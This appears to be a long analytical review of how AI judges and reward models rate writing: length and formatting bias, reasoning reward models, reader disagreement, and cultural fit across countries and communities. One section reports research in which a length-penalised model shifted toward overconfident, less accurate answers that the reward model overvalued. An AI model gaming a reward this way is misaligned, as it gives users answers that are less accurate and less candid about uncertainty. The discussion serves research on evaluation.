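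Ying and colleagues most emphasize a third result, in which a single generative reward model scored 81.8% on the English pairs. They conclude that judging style may require written reasoning before the verdict.

| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The six results average 64.6%, which is above 52.7% but well below 81.8%. The weakest model in the table also reasons before its verdict and is the same size as the strongest, so reasoning alone can't explain the gap. Among the judge models, those with built-in reasoning had no consistent advantage either. The best model's training probably suited this test in some way, and finding out how would be more useful than adding reasoning to every reward model.

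The benchmark has other weaknesses. Only four people annotated the English texts and seven the Chinese ones. Requiring two of three annotators to agree is a weak check, because with only two possible winners, two of three people always agree unless someone scores a tie. The results tables have no human score to compare the models with. The preferred English texts were also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the others. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, but a judge that favours long texts could still score higher because of the difference.

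Two rows of the English results, for NVIDIA's AceMath-7B and Skywork's Gemma-2-27B, also show the same accuracy in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Dropping it would raise the average for standard reward models only from 52.7% to 53.5%. A bigger objection is that AceMath was built for mathematics, so its failure is weak evidence about reward models that developers would use for style.

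Ying and colleagues stress that accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly every result is a multiple of one eleventh. If there were only 11 poems to compare, 18.2% is two correct and 81.8% is nine, and swings of that size are much less surprising.

The scale also reflects a particular taste, because the top score requires originality. That suits a short story, but a condolence message can be competent, predictable and exactly what the occasion needs. A judge trained on these labels might learn to penalise such a message.

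### Stories that divide their readers

When two texts are both good, people may not agree on which is better, so a judge has no shared preference to match. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether models trained to reason at length write better short stories. The researchers made 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training. Seven students of English or psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, read every pair without knowing which model wrote each story. They picked the better story overall and on each of five qualities, including empathy, authenticity and narrative complexity.

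The judge combined three models in five configurations, each handling the quality it had judged most accurately in earlier tests. It scored every story from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the story with the higher average won. On an older set of 97 stories, its scores had correlated reasonably well with people's, at 0.64.

| Share preferring the reasoning model | Readers | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 over GPT-4o, automatic reasoning | 60.0% | 100% |
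| GPT-5 over GPT-4o, high reasoning | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| all pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The readers showed no statistically significant overall preference for one model over another once the researchers allowed for differences between readers. The judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs.

Part of the contrast comes from turning scores into wins. The judge scored the reasoning models' stories only 0.41 points higher on average, but a small but consistent lead becomes a win nearly every time. There are similar signs of exaggeration in *EmplifAI* (2026), which tests Japanese medical dialogues. Crowd workers gave the judge's highest-rated models lower scores than the judge did, and its lowest-rated models slightly higher ones, while the ranking stayed much the same.

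In the DeepSeek pairs, the judge nearly always picked R1 while readers leaned towards V3, so it agreed with the majority of readers on only 30% of pairs. Agreement below chance can therefore reflect a real difference in preferences, although this case rests on 20 pairs.

The researchers look most closely at a pair of stories about bereavement. In GPT-4o's story, a young woman called Lucy spends a morning at her grandmother's house with a photograph in her pocket. At the end, the reader learns that her brother is dead and that today is his birthday. GPT-5's story addresses someone clearing out a family home, and its last line reveals that the narrator is the house. All five configurations of the judge preferred GPT-5's story on every quality, but five of the seven readers preferred GPT-4o's.

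Like the judge, five of the seven readers found GPT-5's story more engaging, and five found it more complex. All seven thought GPT-4o's story showed more empathy, but the judge rated the two almost equally on empathy, with combined scores of 5.0 for GPT-5 and 4.9 for GPT-4o. The unanimity of the five configurations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of them use the same model, Llama 3.1 70B.

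Why the judge preferred the reasoning models' stories is unclear. It tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost equal length, and the judge still picked R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. Other researchers have found that judges can favor familiar wording, but that doesn't explain the preference either, because the reasoning model's wording was less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B in all 60 pairs. Newer judges, or judges that compare the stories directly, might behave differently.

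Any two readers chose the same overall winner 51.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This doesn't seem to be due to carelessness, since each reader typically spent between two and seven minutes on a pair, and for six of the seven, at least one quality closely tracked their overall choice. They weighed the qualities differently, with some caring most about engagement and authenticity and others about several qualities at once. They could also agree when the difference was large enough. All seven chose the same story in three pairs, preferring the reasoning model's story in two and its rival's in one. The judge picked the reasoning model's story in all three.

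Readers agreed more on empathy than on any other quality. GPT-5 won about 69% of their votes on it against GPT-4o, a statistically significant lead, despite a widespread complaint that GPT-5 "reads colder". That complaint is about a chat assistant, so it may still be true of conversations.

A developer can use the agreement figures to estimate roughly how many readers are needed. If r is the reliability of one reader's choices, an average with a reliability of 0.8 requires 4(1 − r)/r readers. That is about 17 readers per pair for empathy, where r was 0.19, and nearly 200 for narrative complexity, where r was 0.02. A small group will therefore produce much more reliable tone labels when asked which message shows more empathy than when asked to judge a quality that readers understand differently.

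## Judging depth, length and format

Readers can usually tell whether an answer explains anything, even though they may disagree about how complex a story is. But explaining takes words, so a judge can easily mistake a long answer for a deep one.

Suppose a user asks why salt melts ice. One answer is 80 words long:

> Salt is one of the most popular ways to deal with ice. It lowers the freezing point of water, which makes the ice melt. It is cheap, easy to find and simple to use, so it's a good choice for icy paths, steps and driveways. Many councils spread it on roads before a cold night, and many households keep a bag by the door.

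Another is 41 words long:

> Where ice touches water, it is always melting and refreezing at once. Dissolved salt slows the refreezing but not the melting, so the ice shrinks. In a very hard frost, even strong brine can't slow the refreezing enough, so sand is a better choice.

The short answer is half the length of the long one but has more depth, because it describes what happens where ice meets water, and a reader could use that to predict that sugar would melt ice too. The long answer's only fact about how salt works is that it lowers the freezing point, which nearly restates the question.

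### How a judge comes to reward length

Length is a useful cue because longer answers are often better. If the longer answer is better in 70% of a developer's pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer will be right 70% of the time. But it will be wrong on every pair where the shorter answer is better, as with the two salt answers.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images, measures this bias by taking a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracting its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that scores 80% on the first kind and 60% on the second has a length bias of 20 points. The word counter, which always picks the longer answer, has a bias of 100 points.

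Overall accuracy can hide such a bias because it depends on how often the cue misleads. The same paper shows this for informativeness, which tends to go with length. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and judges scored above 65%. When the researchers resampled the pairs so that it was wrong half the time, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Always picking the more informative answer would have scored 68% and then 50%, so the judges were probably doing something close to that.

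Training makes the problem worse. An assistant can pad any answer, and a reward model that has learned to favor length will score the padded answer higher. As padding becomes more common, length misleads the judge in more comparisons.

### People and GPT-4 Turbo on the same pairs

People also favour longer answers, so the bias doesn't come only from judge models. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI feedback on about 10,000 pairs of answers from the public dataset MultiPref. Each pair has two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Each person labelled only some of the pairs, so a column such as "Expert 1" in the table below combines labels from several people.

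Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity, or marked the trait as irrelevant to the pair. Findeis and colleagues then measured how much each set of labels favours the trait:

strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one answer as showing more of the trait. Kappa here measures agreement between Gemini's picks and the judge's preferences, with chance agreement set at 50%. Strength is kappa times relevance. For example, if Gemini picks one answer as more verbose in 80% of pairs and a judge prefers that answer in 70% of those, kappa is 0.4 and strength is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. A negative strength means the judge tends to prefer answers with less of the trait.

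Of the 40 traits on their standard list, these are the five on which the sets of labels differed most.

| The preferred answer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Non-expert 1 | Non-expert 2 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
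| is more concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

All the judges lean the same way, experts generally the least and GPT-4 Turbo the most, though one set of non-expert labels matches GPT-4 Turbo on conciseness. These differences are small compared with the preferences the judges share. A developer who replaced GPT-4 Turbo with experts would still train on labels that favor verbosity about four-fifths as strongly.

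Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules than people do, and non-experts simpler rules than experts, so that a list of traits explains more of their choices. Alternatively, the human labels may just be noisier. Random labels favour no trait, so noise alone would reduce the strength of every trait in the same proportion. If somebody labels a fifth of the pairs at random, for example, every strength falls by a fifth.

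Non-experts' preference for verbosity is about 97% as strong as GPT-4 Turbo's, and their preference for structure is 86 to 90% as strong. The figures are lower for bold text (76 to 81%) and formality (71 to 76%). GPT-4 Turbo seems to share non-experts' preference for length and to have an additional preference for formal, heavily formatted answers.

Noise could explain more of the gap between experts and non-experts. Averaged over both sets of labels, the experts' traits are about 84% as strong as the non-experts' on verbosity, formality and conciseness, 88% on structure and 94% on bold text. Careless labelling would produce a fairly equal reduction like this, but so would experts deciding one pair in six purely on which answer is right.

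The additional preference for formality and bold text is less certain than the shared preference for length, because it depends on Gemini's marks. Two team members checked Gemini on 101 pairs, but not for formality or bold text. When they and Gemini both considered a trait relevant, they agreed with Gemini on which answer was more verbose 95% of the time and which was more structured 89% of the time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated Gemini's work on other answers, its marks for casual language were very different. Compared with GPT-4o, a version of GPT-5.1 had a strength of 0.63 by Haiku's marks and 0.03 by Gemini's.

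Random mistakes by Gemini would weaken all five columns equally. But if Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo judge formality similarly to each other and differently from people, only GPT-4 Turbo's column would look stronger. GPT-4 Turbo also dates from 2024, so its figures are a poor guide to how strong a current model judge's preferences are.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judge answers to their own questions, also favoured structure (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that competed there was much wordier than the one Meta released. The visitors' preference for verbosity was only about half as strong as that of MultiPref's labellers. People may be less impressed by length when they know what they wanted to find out, but the different questions and answers in the two datasets could also explain the gap.

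### Models write longer answers than they choose

A model can favor longer answers more strongly when writing than when judging. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked models to write five answers to the same request that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. Separately, the models chose between two answers that people had already compared.

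For each factor, such as length or number of facts, the researchers counted the pairs in which the preferred answer had more of it, subtracted the number in which it had less, and divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. A result of 1 for length means the preferred answer was always longer, and 0 means it was longer as often as it was shorter. When the models wrote the answers, the one written for the higher score counted as "preferred".

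| Weight on length | Model as writer | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, summaries | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, summaries | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, helpful answers | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, helpful answers | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

GPT-4o nearly always wrote a longer answer when it tried to write a better one. It gave length much less weight when judging answers. Compared with people, it gave length somewhat more weight for summaries and less for helpful answers. The judging figures may slightly understate the models' preferences, because ties pull the figures towards zero and the researchers had removed the pairs that people called a tie.

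When people chose between helpful answers from a Reddit forum about academic life, the strongest factor was whether the answer addressed the question, at 0.25, but no single factor dominated. For summaries, the strongest factors were matching the original post's intent and formality, both at about 0.59.

Two GPT-4o summaries of the same post show how length can grow without depth. The post is from someone who has discovered a $500 gas bill from an old college house. The summary written to earn a 5 has 93 words and ten facts, while the one written to earn a 3 has 61 words and nine facts and covers slightly more of the post. Some of the extra words in the longer summary are about the person being new to Reddit. People preferred the shorter summary, but across 90 pairs of GPT-4o's summaries, most annotators preferred the higher-scored version in 72% of pairs, so their labels would mostly have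 rewarded the longer summaries too.

AI feedback often uses models both to critique an answer and to revise it, so the gap between how they write and how they judge matters. Oh and colleagues tested this on 100 Reddit posts. When models tried to improve a summary without feedback, the factors that increased tended to be ones people care less about. When GPT-4o first compared two drafts and explained its choice, revisions based on that explanation moved towards what people value. For GPT-4o's own revisions, the correlation with people's priorities was 0.45, compared with −0.07 and −0.29 for two methods without feedback. The correlation compares lists of factors, so it doesn't establish that people liked the revised summaries more. In one explanation, GPT-4o criticised "unnecessary specifics", which its own high-scoring summaries tended to include.

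### Padding and formatting with newer judges

The cleanest way to separate length from depth is to vary one and hold the other constant. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Another 50 pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chat assistants use for headings, lists and bold text. An unbiased judge should call all these pairs ties. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the padded or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other.

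| Judge | Padded version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Length bias clearly varies between judges, and a judge can penalize padding and still strongly prefer bullet points. Claude's apparent preference for brevity is a difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. The preference for markdown is far too large to be chance in four of the five judges.

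To test whether markdown is just easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of those pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four biased judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that these judges give formatting more credit than readers do. Earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that rich formatting sways people too, so human labels would probably reduce this bias but not remove it.

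Soumik also cut 25 good answers short. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs, which shows that missing content does affect their choices. But an answer that stops partway is easy to spot. The two salt answers are harder to tell apart because both are complete and only one explains anything. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and one person ran the whole study, so a developer should repeat the test on the judge they plan to use.

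*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* uses a much larger dataset of 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, compared by 102 researchers. It estimates the effect of length while holding constant how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. Answers with more unique content won more often, by 4.2 percentage points for a typical difference (one standard deviation). Length had no significant effect.

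In MultiPref, by contrast, experts clearly favoured verbose answers. But the MultiPref figures don't adjust for content, so an expert who prefers an answer with more in it counts as preferring verbosity. The scientists were also judging answers in fields they knew. Two of the judge models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, strongly favoured longer answers even after the adjustment for content. A third, Skywork, which was trained specifically to judge, showed almost no length bias.

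References can also make an answer look deeper than it is. The scientists slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, by 1.8 points for a typical difference in range, but they preferred fewer citations overall. The judge models rewarded a wider range about three to four times as strongly, although they couldn't open the sources to check whether they supported the answer.

### Adjusting for length and style

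Telling a judge to ignore length seems to do very little. When the same study added such an instruction to the prompt, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

Length control corrects the results after the judge has given its verdicts, much as Lee and colleagues did with people's rankings. Soumik credits Dubois and colleagues with introducing length-controlled win rates in 2024. In simplified form, the method fits

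P(X beats Y) = sigmoid(q_X − q_Y + β · d)

Here q_X and q_Y are the estimated qualities of two assistants, d is the difference in length between their answers, and β is how strongly length sways the judge. Setting d to zero gives the corrected win rate. Suppose X writes longer answers and wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a sigmoid input of 0.41. If length contributes 0.30, the remaining 0.11 gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

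The correction assumes that length has no value of its own. If X writes longer answers because it explains more, β includes some of the effect of the explanation, so the corrected win rate penalises X for its depth. Adding a measure of content to the formula, as the study of scientific questions did, reduces this problem because β then reflects only the part of length that doesn't come with new content. Such a measure can still fail to distinguish an explanation from a list of extra facts.

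Style control extends the same idea to formatting. Chatbot Arena uses it to estimate how assistants would rank if their answers were formatted alike. However, it can also discount formatting that makes an answer better. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, but someone who asks for a condolence message will find it harder to send one if they get a bulleted list of five drafts. If the formula has one value of β for lists, it treats both cases the same, so an assistant that uses lists only where they help will lose some of the credit it deserves.

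Adjusted win rates are useful for comparing assistants, but they don't change what an assistant learns. For that, developers sometimes subtract a penalty for length from the reward during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using the reward

r(x, y) − λ · n/100

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score and n is the number of tokens in the answer. With λ set to 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points, and with λ set to 8 it loses 24.

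The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and did worse on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues explain that training reinforces whatever raises the score, so when longer answers no longer raise it, training reinforces other qualities that the reward model overvalues, such as confidence.

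A simpler explanation may be that phrases like "I think" and "this may be out of date" use tokens, so a penalty on tokens discourages them. In that case, the model would sound more confident even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Either way, the user gets a shorter answer that is less accurate and gives less warning that it might be wrong.

Developers could easily miss this because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and training produces answers of a different kind. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 corrections for biases like this and found that none was published with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it elsewhere. They recommend examining the answers the corrected reward produces, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with accuracy.

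### Matching lengths and scoring qualities separately

A developer can also remove length as a cue by comparing only answers of similar length, as WritingPreferenceBench partly did. In their test of advice on personal dilemmas, Zhao and colleagues suggested a limit of 250 words and shortened longer answers, ending them at a complete sentence. Some models wrote far less than the limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 115 words and ranked last of 20, while its predecessor averaged 228 and ranked fourth. When the researchers excluded the models that fell well short of the limit, length bias was no longer significant.

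A limit like this stops an assistant from winning by writing more, but a shorter answer can still lose because of its length. The limit may also cut off the sentence explaining the advice. Selecting pairs that already match in length avoids cutting answers, but it excludes pairs like the two salt answers. A reward model trained only on matched pairs learns nothing from them about when a short answer is better, and it may still favor longer answers because its training data doesn't discourage this.

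With separate scores, a developer can keep those pairs. The developer can ask which answer explains more and, separately, which layout suits the request, instead of asking which answer is better. The developer decides how much each score counts, and can give layout more weight for a recipe than for a condolence message. Using the same weight for every request would have the same problem as style control.

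Soumik tested a similar method, in which the judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving its verdict. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the result was a tie if its verdicts disagreed. Together, the rubric and the order swap raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The rubric may not account for the whole gain, because the judges could ignore their own scores when they chose a winner. Some of the gain could come from the additional ties, since people had also called some of those pairs ties.

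Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee independent scores. Hosking and colleagues found that one bad impression lowered people's ratings of unrelated qualities, and a neat layout might raise a depth score in the same way. A developer can check this by adding a paragraph about councils and driveways to the short salt answer, or by splitting the answer into bullet points. Neither change adds any explanation, so if the depth score rises, the judge is still rewarding length or format.

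## Judging cultural fit

Readers almost anywhere could agree that the short salt answer explains more than the long one, but they are less likely to agree on how an assistant should criticise somebody's work.

Suppose a user shares a project plan and asks what the assistant thinks. A direct reply lists the errors. An indirect one praises the structure, then asks whether the user has had a chance to look at the budget again. In a pool of labellers, 80% belong to a group that prefers the direct reply 75% of the time, and 20% belong to a group that prefers it 20% of the time. The share of labels in favour of the direct reply is

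0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 20% = 64%

A reward model trained on these labels scores the direct reply higher by ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58, for every user. The gap would be 1.10 with labels from the larger group alone and −1.39 with labels from the smaller group alone. The smaller group dislikes directness more than the larger group likes it, but its labels only narrow the gap. The direct reply scores higher until the smaller group makes up more than 45% of the pool.

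None of these labellers made a mistake, and more labels from the same pool would only make the 64% estimate more precise. The reward model can suit both groups only if the prompt gives some clue about the user's group, as a request in Thai might. If everybody writes in English, there may be no clue, and the group that mostly dislikes directness then gets a direct assistant.

### Wider pools of labellers

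Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were designed to include feedback from people beyond the usual contractors. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Findeis and colleagues describe its data as demographically diverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed a slightly smaller subset of it.

The evidence on tone and format from these datasets is mostly averages. In PRISM, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that, averaged over all participants, reasoning and nuance raised an answer's chance of winning, and toxicity sometimes did too. Wedgwood and colleagues combined both datasets with Chatbot Arena and concluded that people like flexibility and uncertainty more than judge models do. These results describe a broader public than a vendor's workforce, but they don't establish whether people in Brazil and Germany, for example, want the same tone or amount of formatting.

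Widening the pool of labellers also doesn't remove the problem with averages. If the smaller group in the example grew from 20% to 40% of the pool, the pooled preference for directness would fall from 64% to 53%. The reward model would score the two replies almost equally, which suits neither group. A diverse dataset helps most when it records who gave each label, because a developer can then train or test on each group separately.

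### How far standards differ between countries

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 crowd workers, five in each of 12 countries, to judge short written scenes in which an assistant might be behaving badly. The scenes covered six risky behaviours, including stereotyping, political bias and encouraging a delusion. Workers answered "yes", "partially" or "no" for each scene, producing 1,860 labels.

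In one scene, a user believes in *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation for illness. The assistant rejects the explanation and names medical causes, but agrees to help the user log a visit alongside the symptoms. The workers had to decide whether this help validates the belief. Workers in all 12 countries tended to be lenient about delusions, but they differed on much else. In Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, most workers answered "yes" to stereotyping in some scenes where majorities elsewhere called it partial or absent.

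The scenes tested 11 questions of this kind, and the majority answer was the same in every country for only one. Ayad and colleagues count four questions on which countries gave opposite answers. However, they report in one caption that eight questions drew all three answers, which must include both "yes" and "no".

Some of this variation may come from the scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote separate versions for each country, so workers in Nigeria and Germany never judged the same text. With five workers per country, one person's change of mind can also switch the majority. People in the same country often disagreed. The weighted kappa between workers was 0.54 in Nigeria but 0.10 in France, so a three-to-two majority in France is weak evidence of a shared French standard.

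In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an American pool and a mainland Chinese pool rate the same 626 images, which avoided the problem of different material. Each image came with a question about food, fashion or architecture that has no factual answer. Convenience-store food is a typical subject, because Americans tend to associate it with low quality, while in mainland China it can mean a fresh and reliable meal. The five people in each pool were all familiar with both cultures and rated the images from 1 to 5.

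People within each pool gave similar ratings, with a reliability of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, where 1 is perfect. But the two pools' average ratings differed by 1.77 points on a typical image, and the correlation between them was −0.12. Both pools could tell which culture an image came from, so they disagreed only about how good it was.

The researchers took the negative correlation to mean that images the Americans rated higher tended to get slightly lower ratings from the Chinese pool. Within narrower groups of images, however, the correlations were positive, at 0.04 to 0.39. On average, the Americans rated American images 2.2 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese pool rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. The pools' tastes therefore seem to have overlapped a little within each group of images, but each pool preferred images from its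 own culture. The researchers chose many items because they expected the pools to disagree, so the size of the gap doesn't describe Americans and Chinese people in general.

### Judges that rarely give low scores

Lee, Sharma and colleagues then had six models, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, rate the same images. The models' ratings were closer to the Chinese pool's, with an average distance of 1.03 points compared with 1.37 for the American pool. The difference came from the Chinese images, on which the models' ratings were 0.94 points from the Chinese pool's and 1.83 from the American pool's.

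The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, which explains much of their apparent Chinese taste, even in Claude and GPT. On 213 images that the Americans rated at 2 or below, the models gave such low ratings only 10 to 24% of the time. A judge that stays around 3 and above will be closer to whichever pool liked the image, and here that was usually the Chinese pool. If the researchers had picked more images that the Chinese pool disliked, the same tendency could have looked like American taste.

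*DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) reports similarly high scores from much weaker judge models. Seven small models adapted American maths problems for Indian readers, and five raters from different parts of India scored the results for cultural relevance from 0 to 5. The raters' averages for the seven models ranged from 0.75 to 2.68, while two judge models gave averages of 2.71 to 3.56. The adaptations that people scored at 0.75 got 2.71 from one judge and 3.21 from the other.

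One of the two judges, Mistral 7B, gave all seven models averages between 3.17 and 3.35, so it hardly distinguished between them. Both judges have only seven or eight billion parameters, and their averages may cover a different sample of adaptations from the one people scored. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a current large model would judge cultural fit.

The adaptations do show what a judge can miss. In one problem, Billy sells DVDs on a Tuesday, which the adapted version changes to Rohan selling CDs at Diwali. Sahoo and colleagues accept the new name and the festival but object that selling CDs has no meaningful connection with Diwali. A judge that looks for Indian names and festivals would give the adaptation credit. A similar judge might also credit an otherwise American condolence note with a local religious phrase added.

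Scores can also be far too high for one community and too low for another. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, studied 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, set in five African communities. Nineteen members of those communities and five judge models scored the stories for cultural fit from 0 to 100. Members of the Xichangana community in Mozambique gave the stories set in their community an average of 24.5, while the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. On Kikuyu stories, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 gave scores 14 to 16 points lower than the community members did.

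How much inflated scores matter depends on how a developer uses them. If a judge adds 40 points to every Xichangana story, the difference between any two of those stories stays the same, so the preference label does too. But a developer who keeps every story with a score above 50 would keep many that the community finds inadequate. The inflated scores would also make the assistant look as good for Xichangana readers as for anyone else.

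### Ranking answers as a community would

Preference labels depend more on whether a judge puts the stories in the right order. The table below compares the judges' scores with each community's average scores. The last column shows agreement among the members of each community, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Community | Correlation between judges and community | Agreement within the community |
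|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Hausa | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Xichangana | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.63 |

The five judges ranked Luo stories very much as Luo readers did, but for AmaXhosa stories, no judge's rankings had a statistically significant correlation with readers' rankings after correction for multiple tests.

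Human disagreement explains only part of the pattern. Ayad and colleagues found that judges matched people best where people agreed with each other, and they name Nigeria as an example. The Xichangana results fit that finding, since readers in that community agreed least and gave scores so close together that they barely ranked the stories. But Luo readers agreed among themselves about as much as AmaXhosa readers did, and the judges still did far better for one community than for the other. With only about 40 stories per community, each correlation is uncertain, but the gap between these two is too large to plausibly be chance. Ochieng and colleagues don't explain the gap, and a developer couldn't have predicted it from how much readers agreed.

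Interviews with the readers suggest what a judge would have to notice. Stories for three communities outside Zimbabwe mentioned *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food. One AmaXhosa story described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as something to eat. A judge with enough knowledge could catch these mistakes and name them in a critique.

Other stories contained no mistakes but were generic. An AmaXhosa reader called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". A judge may miss this failure and give the story a high score because there is no faulty line to cite, just as there is none in a condolence message that is cold because of what it leaves out.

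The best judge in *CuBEs*, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed reasonably well on average with the majority answer in each country (weighted kappa 0.633), and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well (0.631). Workers agreed much less with each other (0.28), but a majority of five is steadier than any one worker. Ayad and colleagues also found that the judges' answers varied less between countries than people's did. The judges tended towards one common standard, which can match the majority in many countries without adapting to any of them.

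The design may have made agreement easier, because people and judges read the same justification for each answer, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, before choosing. A Claude model might have had an advantage with text that another Claude model wrote, although Gemini did just as well. All the scenes were in English and tested risky behaviour. Ayad and colleagues leave open whether politeness and empathy, which matter more for everyday helpfulness, would vary in the same way.

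Applying one judge's standard to every country can also distort comparisons between them. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when the scenes named no country, but an average of 2.72 across the 12 countries. The scenes without a country featured disputes like those between American conservatives and progressives, while some of the others concerned religion or colonial history. Claude may be more balanced on those subjects, but Gemini 3 Flash judged all the scenes and may be worse at detecting bias in politics it has less information about.

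### Telling a judge whose taste to use

One remedy is to tell the judge which culture to judge for. Lee, Sharma and colleagues asked the six models to rate images as an American or as a Chinese person would. This helped somewhat, as the average distance from a pool's ratings was 0.81 points when the instruction matched the culture of the image and 1.09 when it didn't. But on Chinese images, five of the six models' ratings were still closer to the Chinese pool's even when the models were told to rate as Americans.

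The researchers then showed the models five examples of one pool's ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5. The share of Chinese images that got a 5 rose by four to seven percentage points, while the share that got a 1 or 2 stayed about the same. Whether the examples came from Americans or Chinese made almost no difference. More examples might work better, but this result is a reason to test such a prompt before relying on it to teach a judge a pool's taste or the use of low scores.

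Choosing a judge whose developer was from the right country didn't help much either. With the image and prompt held constant, the developer's country shifted the balance between the two pools by only about 0.1 points.

Naming the user's country seems to matter when models give advice. For *The Culture Within* (2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues built 9,261 everyday situations from published descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should set aside and open later. Three models first gave advice in response to prompts that didn't name the country. Their advice fitted the documented norms 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. When the prompt named the country, the gap shrank to between 7 and 9 points.

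These models were writing advice rather than labelling it, but an AI judge that isn't told the user's country may have the same default. Training on its labels could then fit an assistant's answers to habits in Chicago, even when someone in Jakarta asks in English what to do with a present. Naming the country adds only a few words to the judge's prompt.

### When the norm is written down

Judges do better when they have a documented norm to check against. Arif and colleagues used two judge models to decide whether each piece of advice followed the documented norm, and compared the results with 105 labels from three people. The models matched the labels 86 to 87% of the time, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73, and were slightly stricter than the people.

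*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge models' explanations of why a behaviour would be acceptable in a given culture. GPT-5 scored whether an explanation covered the whole norm, reflected the particular subgroup, showed an understanding of a symbol's meaning, and connected the norm to the person and the situation. On 400 responses, its scores correlated with those of three trained annotators at 0.72 to 0.81.

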